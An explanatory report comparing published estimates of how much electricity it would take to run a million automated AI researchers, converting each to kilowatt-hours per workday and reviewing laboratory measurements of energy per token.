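# The electricity needed to run large populations of automated AI researchers

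## What is being estimated, and in what units

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher with little or no supervision. The leading AI companies want to build one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the company to have one by 2028, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) already includes a measure of how much AI research and development is done by AI. A company can copy software, so once it has one automated researcher it can run as many copies as its chips and power supply allow. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level systems could work at once, puts the human workforce behind recent AI progress at between thousands and tens of thousands of researchers. If a company ran a million automated researchers, would their electricity use match that of a town, the output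 of a large power station, or that of a country?

Estimates of the electricity needed to run AI researchers depend partly on measurements of how much text each one processes in a day and how much energy that takes, and partly on definitions. Very different estimates sometimes make the same physical assumptions and differ only in what they count as one researcher, or in whether they include the electricity used by the researcher's experiments.

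### Power and energy

A watt is a rate of one joule of energy per second. A watt-hour is the amount of energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A data center's power is measured in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts), and the energy used for a day's work is measured in kilowatt-hours.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts. A megawatt therefore supplies roughly 800 households and a gigawatt roughly 800,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses the same ratio (300 megawatts for 250,000 households) and equates a gigawatt with the output of one nuclear reactor. Ostrovsky also gives 1.7 gigawatts for Seattle at its peak, about 7 gigawatts for the largest power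 plant in the United States, and 120 gigawatts for the average draw of all US industry.

The human brain, at the other end, runs on about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives a lower figure of 12 watts. A million brains therefore draw between 12 and 20 megawatts. At 20 watts, a brain uses just under half a kilowatt-hour in 24 hours. It is fair to compare that full 24-hour figure with a day of AI work, because the brain also uses power during sleep.

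### From tokens to kilowatt-hours

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Training produces a model, and running the trained model is called inference. During inference, the model processes its input in bulk and then writes its output one token at a time, with a separate pass through the model for each token. An output token therefore uses more electricity than an input token.

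Token counts are harder to interpret for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor. At each step, the whole record of the agent's work so far goes back in as input. If an agent takes 100 steps and its record averages 50,000 tokens, its input adds up to 5 million tokens, even though the record may never have grown beyond 100,000. Nearly all of the 5 million is cached input, which is text that the model has already processed and whose intermediate results the computer has kept in memory. Cached input still takes some electricity, since the stored results take up memory and every new token draws on them, but it takes much less than new input. A statement that an agent "used 5 million tokens" could therefore describe very different amounts of electricity, depending on how much of the input was cached.

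With that caution, the energy of a workday is a product of three terms:

**energy per workday = tokens per workday × joules per token × overhead**

The result is in joules, and dividing it by 3.6 million converts it to kilowatt-hours. The joules per token must be an average over the agent's actual mix of new input, cached input and output tokens. Calculating the energy for each kind of token separately and adding the results is better still.

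Overhead is the electricity used for cooling and lost in power conversion. The industry measures it with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total power entering a data center divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 across the sites it surveyed, 1.36 when weighted by site size, and 1.3 or lower at new large sites. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as an industrial process turning energy into tokens, lists 1.08 to 1.09 for the leading sites. An AI company would presumably run its automated researchers in large new data centers, so a PUE between 1.1 and 1.3 is a better guess than the survey average.

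PUE counts the whole server as computing equipment, including its ordinary processors, networking and fans. A PUE below 2 is therefore compatible with Ostrovsky's statement that less than half of the power in an AI data center goes to the AI chips themselves, which implies a multiplier above 2 from chip power to total power. Joules per token measured at the chip should be scaled by this larger multiplier, and joules per token measured at the server's plug by the PUE. Confusing the two puts the answer wrong by a factor approaching two.

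In an example with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, a worker uses 2 million tokens a day at 1.2 joules each, and data center overhead multiplies the server's energy use by 1.5. The worker therefore uses 2.4 million joules a day at the server and 3.6 million at the data center's meter, which is exactly one kilowatt-hour. A million such workers use a million kilowatt-hours a day, an average of about 42 megawatts. Each worker averages about 42 watts, around twice the power a human brain uses.

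The average assumes that every worker completes one workday of work seven days a week; a five-day week would lower it to 30 megawatts. It also assumes that the work is spread evenly around the clock. If all million workers ran during the same eight hours, they would draw 125 megawatts during those hours and nothing for the other sixteen. No company would run them that way, because the chips cost far more than the electricity and bring in no revenue while idle.

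Since power rises in proportion to energy per workday, the same conversion serves for any estimate:

| Energy per workday | Average power for a million workers | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 42 MW | 35,000 US households |
| 10 kWh | 420 MW | 350,000 US households |
| 100 kWh | 4.2 GW | four nuclear reactors |
| 1,000 kWh | 42 GW | a third of US industry |

The electricity needed could be on the scale of a town, a power station or a country, depending on the energy used per workday. Tokens per workday is probably the least certain term in that estimate. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as less measured than the others and proposes tracking whether it stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions.

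### Copies and workers

"A million AI researchers" can mean a million copies or a million human-equivalent workers. A copy is one running instance of a model. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI work that matches what one person does in an eight-hour day. The two counts can differ greatly because a copy may not match a person in hours worked, speed or quality.

Working hours are the simplest basis for comparing AI agents with employees. A copy that runs continuously works 21 eight-hour shifts a week, while an employee works five, so it supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. This factor accounts for the difference between two headline numbers for the same hardware. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, express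 the result as the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

An open copy is not always working, however. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports on Anthropic's study of its own staff. By August 2026, the agents they directed were working six hours for every human hour, yet in interactive sessions the agent was idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. A fully automated researcher would not wait for people, but it might well wait for its experiments to finish. A count of open sessions can therefore overstate both the work done and the electricity used.

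Speed matters more. *Counting AGIs* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who describes millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, has a company running a million copies at 50 times human speed. Working three shifts a day, those copies do the work of 150 million human workers. At the invented rate of one kilowatt-hour per workday, they would draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with 42 megawatts if each copy did one workday's work per day. The draw could perhaps be higher still, since serving a model very fast usually takes extra energy per token.

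Quality is the hardest to convert. Li and Bye state that they compare only working hours, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* restricts its count to tasks that AI systems can already perform. The formula can account for some differences in quality. If an agent needs three attempts at a job that a person would get right the first time, the tokens from all three count toward that job. But if the agent never succeeds, its energy per workday is undefined, however little energy each token uses.

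Kilowatt-hours per human-equivalent workday is the safest unit for comparing estimates because it doesn't depend on how fast an AI copy works or how many hours it runs. A copy that works 50 times as fast processes 50 times as many tokens in an hour, but it also completes 50 times as many workdays.

### Running power and whole-project power

Running power is the electricity used for the inference that runs the AI researchers. Whole-project power is all the electricity the project uses, including for experiments that test the researchers' ideas, training new models and serving customers.

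In the AI 2027 forecast, the million fast copies use only 6% of the company's computing power. If electricity divides in the same proportion, the 42 megawatts in the worked example would be part of a project using about 700 megawatts. Experiments account for much of the rest. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final training run of the model they release.

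Running power is what one more researcher would add to an existing project's electricity use, though a researcher with no chips for experiments may not be worth adding. Whole-project power is what a company must get from the grid. Some published figures combine the two. For example, Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a short question to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

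For whole projects, analysts usually count chips before they estimate watts. They count in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

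The H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, and it converts badly into electricity. Epoch AI credits the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle with about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, or 1.6 kilowatts each. For the world's stock of AI chips, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a little over 10 gigawatts for 15 million, or 0.7 kilowatts each. Chips differ in speed per watt, and a site's capacity is more than its chips draw. Companies also rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI often infers the number from a company's power capacity. Converting such an estimate back into gigawatts recovers little more than the original assumption.

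An H100-equivalent also doesn't stand for a fixed number of tokens. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6× while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×.

### Which limit binds first

A limit binds when relaxing it would let a project grow and relaxing anything else would not. *Position* puts this into a formula for a data center's output:

**tokens per second = min(computing speed ÷ computation per token, power ÷ energy per token) × utilization**

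Computing speed means what the chips achieve in practice, power means what reaches the computing equipment, and utilization is the share of the resulting ceiling that turns into actual tokens. The "min" takes the smaller of the two ratios because chips and electricity cannot substitute for each other in the short run. Halving the energy per token therefore doubles the ceiling when power is the smaller ratio, but only lowers the electricity bill when chips are.

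Although nothing physical stops a company from running ten million AI researchers, each addition may contribute less than the last, until the chips and power would do more good elsewhere. In one of the reports that Epoch AI summarizes, Phil Trammell argues that progress could stall even with millions of virtual researchers if nobody can divide up their work, coordinate it and put it back together.

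To compare the three, one has to express each as a number of workers and let each grow at its own rate. The ceilings below are invented, in millions of human-equivalent workers:

| Year | Electricity (doubles yearly) | Chips (quadruple yearly) | Useful return (grows by half yearly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 32 | 64 | 10.1 |

The lowest number in each row sets the limit. Chips limit the project at the start and for a year after, and the useful return limits it from then on, so electricity never does. If the useful return instead tripled every year, it would reach 27 million in year two and 81 million in year three, when electricity, at 32 million, would become the limit.

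The actual growth rates are in dispute, and they are not independent. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while Ostrovsky estimates that data centers' power requirements roughly double each year. Better cooling raises only the limit that electricity sets on the number of researchers. A model that does a day's research in half the tokens raises both that limit and the one set by chips, so the project sooner reaches the point where adding researchers is no longer worthwhile.

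## Desk estimates of the electricity one AI worker needs

Since 2024, several writers have estimated how many AI workers a given stock of chips could run, or how much electricity those workers would need. None of them measured electricity use. They started from chip counts, prices and guesses about how fast people think, and most estimated only the number of workers. Below, "converted" marks every energy figure that does not appear in the source but was calculated from its estimates.

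The conversions use 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other overhead. The corresponding figure is 0.7 kilowatts for the world's whole stock of AI chips and 1.6 kilowatts for the New Carlisle site, so 1.1 could easily be wrong by a third or more. The figures for a million workers assume that each does one workday of work per day, spread evenly around the clock.

Doubling a company's chips doubles both the number of AI workers it can run and the electricity they use, so the electricity per worker stays the same. An estimate can therefore give a usable figure for electricity per worker even if its chip count is outdated or unrealistic.

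### Matching tokens to human thought

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the best-known estimates of how many automated AI researchers could be running. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, projects perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers working day and night by about 2027.

Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, and that a company has tens of millions of chips as fast as Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, at a cost of about $1 per chip per hour. At the time, OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens for its GPT-4 Turbo model, or a dollar for 33,000 tokens. He assumes that a dollar's worth of chip time would produce the same number, so some 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Dividing by 6,000 gives the equivalent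 of 170 million people. He rounds this to 200 million, then halves it to leave chips for experiments.

An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed. The 30 million chips, converted to equivalent H100s, draw 11 gigawatts, or 66 watts for each of the 170 million researchers. Each researcher uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour workday. A million of them working eight hours a day need 22 megawatts averaged over 24 hours, slightly more than a million human brains use.

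This low figure contains two errors with opposite effects. The token count is very small, because eight hours of thought at 100 tokens a minute is only 48,000 tokens, while agents now use millions in a day. The energy per token works out very high, at about 40 joules, because the calculation treats the selling price of a token as if it were the cost of the chip time.

The essay also allows for faster workers, using the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's rule that hardware running k³ copies of a model can instead run one copy k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so the hardware does a fifth as much work. Converted to electricity, this raises the energy per workday from 0.5 to 2.6 kilowatt-hours.

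*Counting AGIs* addresses the same question but defines one worker more carefully. It divides a company's computing power by the amount one human-level system needs, using several rates for human output. The lowest is typing speed, at 1.2 tokens a second. Aschenbrenner's rate works out to 1.7, and reading speed is 5.3. The highest, 13.3, generously allows ten words a second for everything a person thinks, says and writes.

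The choice among these rates matters less than the method used to estimate computation per token. The essay estimates a company's computing power in 2030 by taking the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by then and dividing its computation by 100 days. If computation per token grows in proportion to training computation, at the ratio set by GPT-3, the company can run about 7,800 systems at the highest rate of output. If it stays at GPT-4's level, the company can run 6.1 billion. The results differ by a factor of almost 800,000, though they are for the same year and nearly the same training run.

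*Counting AGIs* calls the fixed ratio its least appealing method. At the other extreme, assuming that models never need more compute to run seems too optimistic. The essay's chip-based estimate is more informative. An H100 running GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens a second. The essay assumes that a leading company in 2030 has 102 million H100-equivalents and a model 100 times the size of GPT-4, so each chip produces 2.56 tokens a second. If each worker produces tokens at reading speed, those chips support 49.5 million workers, or about two chips per worker.

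That converts to 18 kilowatt-hours per workday, or 760 megawatts for a million workers. With the other rates of output and a correction for chips that make better use of their memory, the result ranges from 1.2 to 46 kilowatt-hours. All of these estimates are probably too high for 2030 because they use the present power per chip. GPT-4, at reading speed on an H100, would need only 0.18 kilowatt-hours. The hundredfold difference between this and the 18 kilowatt-hour estimate comes entirely from the guess about the size of the future model.

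The essay finally drops the assumption that a machine's token is worth as much as a human one. It considers values from 0.1, at which the system needs ten tokens where a person needs one, down to 0.00001. (The printed formula divides by this value where it should multiply, but the results in the essay's table are right.) At 0.1, the estimate rises from 18 kilowatt-hours to 180. Overall, the essay estimates that the first population of human-level systems would number between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions.

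### From one company's chips to its workers

In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough to run 7 million digital workers on the tasks its models could already do. Their 90% interval was 400,000 to about 300 million workers.

They estimated the company's daily output of tokens in two ways. First, the chips, running at 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed, perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

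Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens in a workday in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's output would be equivalent to 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, had timed people on. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a task that took a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a workday, so OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches because it was unsure how many human tokens one GPT-5 token is equivalent to. In translation, for example, the model needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

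The 480,000 H100-equivalents draw 530 megawatts. Divided among 7 million workers, that is 1.8 kilowatt-hours per worker per workday, or 75 megawatts for a million workers. The ends of the interval correspond to 32 and 0.04 kilowatt-hours per workday. Using METR's tasks alone would narrow the range to between 0.5 and 5.3 kilowatt-hours. That range is the better guide to agents because it reflects tokens that a model actually used to finish a job.

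OpenAI has more chips now, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grows around fourfold a year. More chips would raise the 7 million figure but leave the 1.8 kilowatt-hours unchanged. The conversion also implies 2.4 joules per token, which newer chips and models may well have changed.

Epoch AI compares its result with an older method, which divides total computing power by the amount needed to match a human brain instead of using tokens. In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match a brain, given the right software. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day are 1.16 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate.

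The ratio of 500 is wrong, because seven million divided by 116,000 is 60. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of about 58 million workers, and the article's summary line still has "tens of millions", so the 500 may be left over from an earlier draft. Even 60 overstates the gap, because the 116,000 brains run day and night and each could do three workdays in 24 hours. Counted in workdays, as the 7 million are, they equal about 350,000 workers, which reduces the ratio to 20.

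The brain-based method implies 36 kilowatt-hours per workday and 1.5 gigawatts for a million workers. Simulating one brain draws 4.6 kilowatts, over 200 times as much as a real brain, in large part because inference achieves only a small share of the chips' nominal speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's nominal speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about twice the figure for a brain. A chip running at that speed could simulate two brains, each using 4.4 kilowatt-hours per workday. At the speed that OpenAI's chips probably achieve, simulating one brain takes about four chips.

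A deeper weakness of the method is that nobody knows how to write software that does a researcher's work with the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second. The electricity a language model uses depends on its size and the length of its work. The brain figure is therefore a guide to what might one day be possible, not to how much electricity an agent uses now.

### Fast copies and slow copies

The AI 2027 compute forecast (April 2025), like Aschenbrenner's essay, describes a company that automates its own research. It projects that in the first quarter of 2027 the company will run 300,000 copies of its AI on 400,000 H100-equivalents. Each copy would produce 230 tokens a second, which the forecast treats as about 20 times the speed of human thought.

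Each copy draws about 1.5 kilowatts. It works around the clock at 20 times human speed, so it completes 60 human workdays a day, using 0.6 kilowatt-hours for each. Matching the output of a million human workers would therefore take about 24 megawatts, while running a million copies would take 1.5 gigawatts. The forecast expects newer chips to need 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, down from 1,000 in 2024, which would cut these figures by almost half.

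The chips' memory affects how many copies they can run and how fast. To produce a token for a copy, a chip must read from memory both the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and the stored record of that copy's work in progress. The chip can read the parameters once and use them for many copies at once, but each copy has its own record. Adding copies therefore produces more tokens from each reading of the parameters, until the records fill the memory and slow everything down.

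AI 2027 does this calculation for an imagined inference chip that has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads it at 720 terabytes a second. A model of 10 trillion parameters, at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for the records. A record of 20,000 tokens takes about 25 gigabytes, so the chip has room for 440 copies. To produce a new token for every copy, the chip must read all 16 terabytes of the model and the records, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

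At the other extreme in the forecast, one model is spread over ten chips and only ten copies share it. The chips read only 5.3 terabytes per token, at ten times the reading speed. Each copy produces 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips run only 1,000 copies.

The slow arrangement produces a total of about 20 million tokens a second, and the fast one produces 1.35 million. If the chips draw the same power either way, the fast arrangement uses about 15 times as much energy per token. At the forecast's figure of 550 watts per chip, that is about 40 joules per token, compared with under 3 for the slow arrangement.

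The company in the forecast stays well short of that extreme. By the same arithmetic, it could reach 230 tokens a second by spreading each model over four chips and letting 300 copies share it. Its output would be only about an eighth lower than in the slow arrangement. A moderate increase in speed reduces output only slightly as long as many copies still share each reading of the parameters.

In the forecast's table, the number of copies rises through 2027 to 400,000, 500,000 and finally 600,000, and their speed climbs to 430 tokens a second, as the company adds chips and the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. The summary, however, gives a million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of the year. It equates that speed with 500 words a second, or about 670 tokens. The copies in the table would produce less than half as many tokens as those in the summary, though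 both use a million H100-equivalents.

At 550 watts per H100-equivalent, the summary's version works out to 0.09 kilowatt-hours per workday and the table's to about 0.2. Both depend on the rapid algorithmic improvement the scenario assumes. The early-2027 figure depends on less improvement, so it is the one to compare with the other estimates.

### A worker that never stops writing

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, from March 2026, estimates that one AI worker needs about 650 watts, including cooling. The worker is an agent that runs 40 hours a week without waiting for instructions and writes 100 tokens a second throughout, a speed the article gives for leading agents of early 2026.

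In an eight-hour day, one AI worker uses 5.2 kilowatt-hours and produces 2.9 million output tokens, at 6.5 joules per token. A million workers need 220 megawatts if their shifts are spread evenly around the clock, or 650 megawatts if they all work at once.

The article estimates how many workers the available electricity and chips could each support. It assumes that 10 gigawatts are available for language-model inference worldwide, enough for 15.4 million workers at 650 watts per worker. It also assumes 3.6 million inference chips in servers of eight. Each server could produce 3,000 tokens a second but averages half of that, because providers keep spare capacity for busy hours. At that average, each server supports 15 workers, for a total of 6.8 million. The article uses this lower number as the limit.

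Neither count allows for the 40-hour week. The 6.8 million agents are all writing at the same moment, and a server could host four times as many if they took turns. The article's costs, however, suggest that each worker has its own chips. It estimates electricity at about $30 a month per worker, which at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour buys 500 kilowatt-hours, or close to 650 watts around the clock. At that power, the 160 hours of actual work would take only 104 kilowatt-hours. If the chips do draw full power around the clock for one worker, the energy per workday is nearer 24 kilowatt-hours.

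The electricity needed for a given amount of work also depends on how much the worker gets done. The article suggests that an agent can produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as a person working without AI, but no more than one person's work when it has to use ordinary desktop software. Taken literally, the first claim would cut the energy per human-equivalent workday of coding to between 0.05 and 0.5 kilowatt-hours. The article gives no measurement to support a factor that large, and a researcher's job involves more than writing code.

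The article also assumes that input takes no electricity, because nearly all of it is cached. This probably lowers the estimate, since even cached input takes some electricity.

### Working back from the price

It is also possible to ignore the chips and follow the money. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand*, the Effective Altruism Forum post from 2026, starts with what a customer pays for a day's tokens and works down to the electricity bill. Its central values are:

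- 12 million tokens at $1.40 per million cost the customer $16.80.
- The provider spends 60% of that, or $10.08, on delivering the tokens.
- Electricity makes up 12% of the delivery cost, or $1.21.
- At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1.21 buys 20 kilowatt-hours.

The post gives a range for each input and samples from these ranges at random hundreds of times. The 20 kilowatt-hours are converted from its central values, so they fall in the middle of a wide spread of results. At that rate, a million workers would need 840 megawatts.

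By the post's estimate, a billion AI workers would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 15% of the world's electricity. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, so this matches 20 kilowatt-hours a day for each worker over 250 working days. AI work equal to that of the whole human workforce would take 20,000 terawatt-hours a year, and five times as much work would take 100,000, about three times the world's present consumption.

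The first version of the post gave much higher figures, 840 kilowatt-hours per workday and 35 gigawatts for a million workers, because it assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million. A reader, Mo Putera, pointed to examples from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for work such as building financial models. Putera estimated that eight hours of an analyst's work cost $7 to $30 in tokens, or 7 to 30 million tokens at the average price of about $1 per million that SemiAnalysis reported. The price was low because most of the tokens were cached input. After this correction, the post's estimate of the energy per workday fell by a factor of about 40.

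Putera's token count came from dividing the money spent by the price per token, and the model multiplies that count by a price again, so the number of tokens nearly cancels out. At 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, $7 to $30 for a day's work becomes 8 to 36 kilowatt-hours. The estimate can be no more accurate than the kilowatt-hours-per-dollar rate.

The rate looks too high because the calculation uses two different electricity prices. The post takes electricity's share of the cost partly from a press report on a one-gigawatt data center that costs $35 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The model then converts the electricity cost to kilowatt-hours at 6 cents each. Using 15 cents in both steps would reduce the 20 kilowatt-hours to about 8.

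The post also makes an error in estimating how efficient agents would have to be to do half of the world's work by 2030 if electricity generation grew by 4,000 terawatt-hours in that time. In its model, agents using 15 million tokens per workday would need 11,000 terawatt-hours. The post describes this as close to its target and concludes that about 10 million tokens would be low enough, but its own numbers give a limit between 5 and 6 million.

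Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) assumes that a quarter of an $8 billion cost is spent on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 20 terawatt-hours. That is 2.5 kilowatt-hours per dollar of cost, close to the 2.0 in the Forum post. The agreement is partly luck, because the share and the price are both about twice as high as in the Forum post, and the two differences largely cancel.

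Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, instead converts the money into rented chip time. From METR's tests, Milkweed estimates that a model costs about $6 for work that takes an expert an hour. That is half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so an eight-hour workday takes four H100-hours. These use 4.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 180 megawatts for a million workers. At the Forum post's 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, the same money would correspond to 59 kilowatt-hours per workday. Electricity makes up only about half a percent of Amazon's rental price, compared with 7% of the token price in the Forum post.

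The great advantage of the price method is that companies know what they spend. According to the investor Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of inference a day in March 2026 and over $600 a day in August. At 0.5 to 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, $600 would mean 300 to 720 kilowatt-hours a day for the agents that one person directs. If OpenAI values its own inference at the prices customers pay, the true electricity use could be far lower. Even so, this spending suggests that AI research may take much more inference than the analyst's work behind the Forum post.

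### Why the results differ

The central estimates range from 0.5 to 36 kilowatt-hours per workday. Including the sources' own variants, the highest estimate is far more than a hundred times the lowest. Very little of this spread comes from disagreement about how much power a chip draws.

The estimates differ most in how many tokens they count as one worker's output. The article on digital employees counts an agent that writes 100 tokens a second as one worker. The same agent would count as about nine workers at the rate AI 2027 uses for early 2027, and as 60 at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute. The higher counts are based on the assumption that a token of machine output achieves as much as a token of human thought, but GPT-5's record on METR's tasks suggests that it usually achieves less. If one of the fast copies in AI 2027 did only one person's work at a time, its workday would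 take 12 kilowatt-hours instead of 0.6.

Cached input can matter nearly as much. Milkweed quotes an average run on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, in which an agent read 29 million tokens and wrote half a million over eight hours. If input takes no energy and output takes 6.5 joules per token, as in *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, the run uses 0.9 kilowatt-hours. At the Forum post's average of 6 joules for every token, read or written, it uses 50 kilowatt-hours. The true figure is presumably between the two, and only measurements of cached and new tokens can show where.

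The energy per token varies because the estimates assume different models and different chip utilization. In *Counting AGIs*, making the model 100 times as large multiplied the result by 100. Utilization has less effect, but *Energy Use of AI Inference* finds that assumptions unlike real commercial service can still overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. Estimates built on token prices also depend on the provider's profit margin. The Forum post subtracts an assumed 40% margin, while Aschenbrenner and Milkweed leave the margin in and count it as chip time.

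Some of the agreement in the table below is therefore accidental. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 arrive at nearly the same energy per workday, although one assumes seven times as many tokens and the other six times as many joules per token. Three estimates deserve more weight because they start from what agents have used or cost on real tasks: Epoch AI's calculation from METR's tasks, Milkweed's estimate, and the Forum post's corrected estimate. They range from roughly 0.5 to 20 kilowatt-hours per workday, or 20 to 840 megawatts for a million workers.

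Calculations of this kind cannot establish that the AI workers would be competent, because each one divides computing power by an assumed amount of work without testing whether the model can do it. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, while a researcher may spend weeks on an idea that fails. The Forum post notes that agents in a large system could also use tokens to monitor and check one another, which a count of finished workdays would leave out. Small specialized models, on the other hand, might do much of the routine work with a fraction of the energy.

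The estimates also cover only running power, without the experiments that the workers would start.

All energy and power figures in the table are converted, except the 650 watts used for the sixth row, which comes from the source. The last column applies other assumptions from the same source, or corrections to them.

| Estimate | Tokens per workday | Joules per token | kWh per workday | Power for a million workers | kWh under other assumptions |
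|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 48,000 | 40 | 0.5 | 22 MW | 2.6 (faster copies) |
| *Counting AGIs*, chips in 2030, reading speed | 150,000 | 430 | 18 | 760 MW | 1.2 to 46 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2.7 million | 2.4 | 1.8 | 75 MW | 0.04 to 32 |
| Epoch AI, brain-based | none | none | 36 | 1.5 GW | 4.4 (chips at full speed) |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 330,000 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 24 MW | 0.09 (late 2027) to 12 (no credit for speed) |
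| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 2.9 million, output only | 6.5 | 5.2 | 220 MW | 0.05 to 24 |
| *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* | 12 million, mostly cached | 6 | 20 | 840 MW | 8 (consistent electricity price) to 840 (first version) |
| Milkweed | none | none | 4.4 | 180 MW | 59 (at the Forum post's rate per dollar) |

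## Laboratory measurements of energy per token

The desk estimates assume between 2.4 and 430 joules per token, so their results depend as much on this figure as on how much text a worker produces. A laboratory can measure energy per token directly by running a model on a known chip and reading the chip's energy counter, but published figures for models of about the same size differ more than tenfold. Most of the difference comes from how many requests the chip serves at once and from what the laboratory counts.

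### Where the energy goes

A chip running a language model uses energy for arithmetic, for moving numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units, and for simply being switched on. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, add these up as follows:

**energy = operations × energy per operation + bytes moved × energy per byte + idle power × time**

Processing a prompt takes less energy per token than generating output, because the chip fetches each parameter from memory once for the whole prompt but again for every output token.

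*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) puts the H100's energy use at 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arithmetic operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, which takes 0.07 joules. Fetching all 140 gigabytes of parameters takes 13 joules, or 180 times as much. Spread over a 2,000-token prompt, the fetch adds less than 0.01 joules per token. If the model is writing one answer for one user, it has to fetch the parameters again for each token, which takes the full 13 joules every time.

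Measurements show a milder version of this imbalance. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on an H100 and on an H200, which has more and faster memory. In one test, the H200 ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 simultaneous requests, each with a 2,048-token prompt. Reading the prompts and writing one token per request took 1,028 joules. When each request wrote 512 tokens, the total was 11,455 joules. Each output token therefore took about 1.3 joules, roughly 40 times the 0.03 joules per input token.

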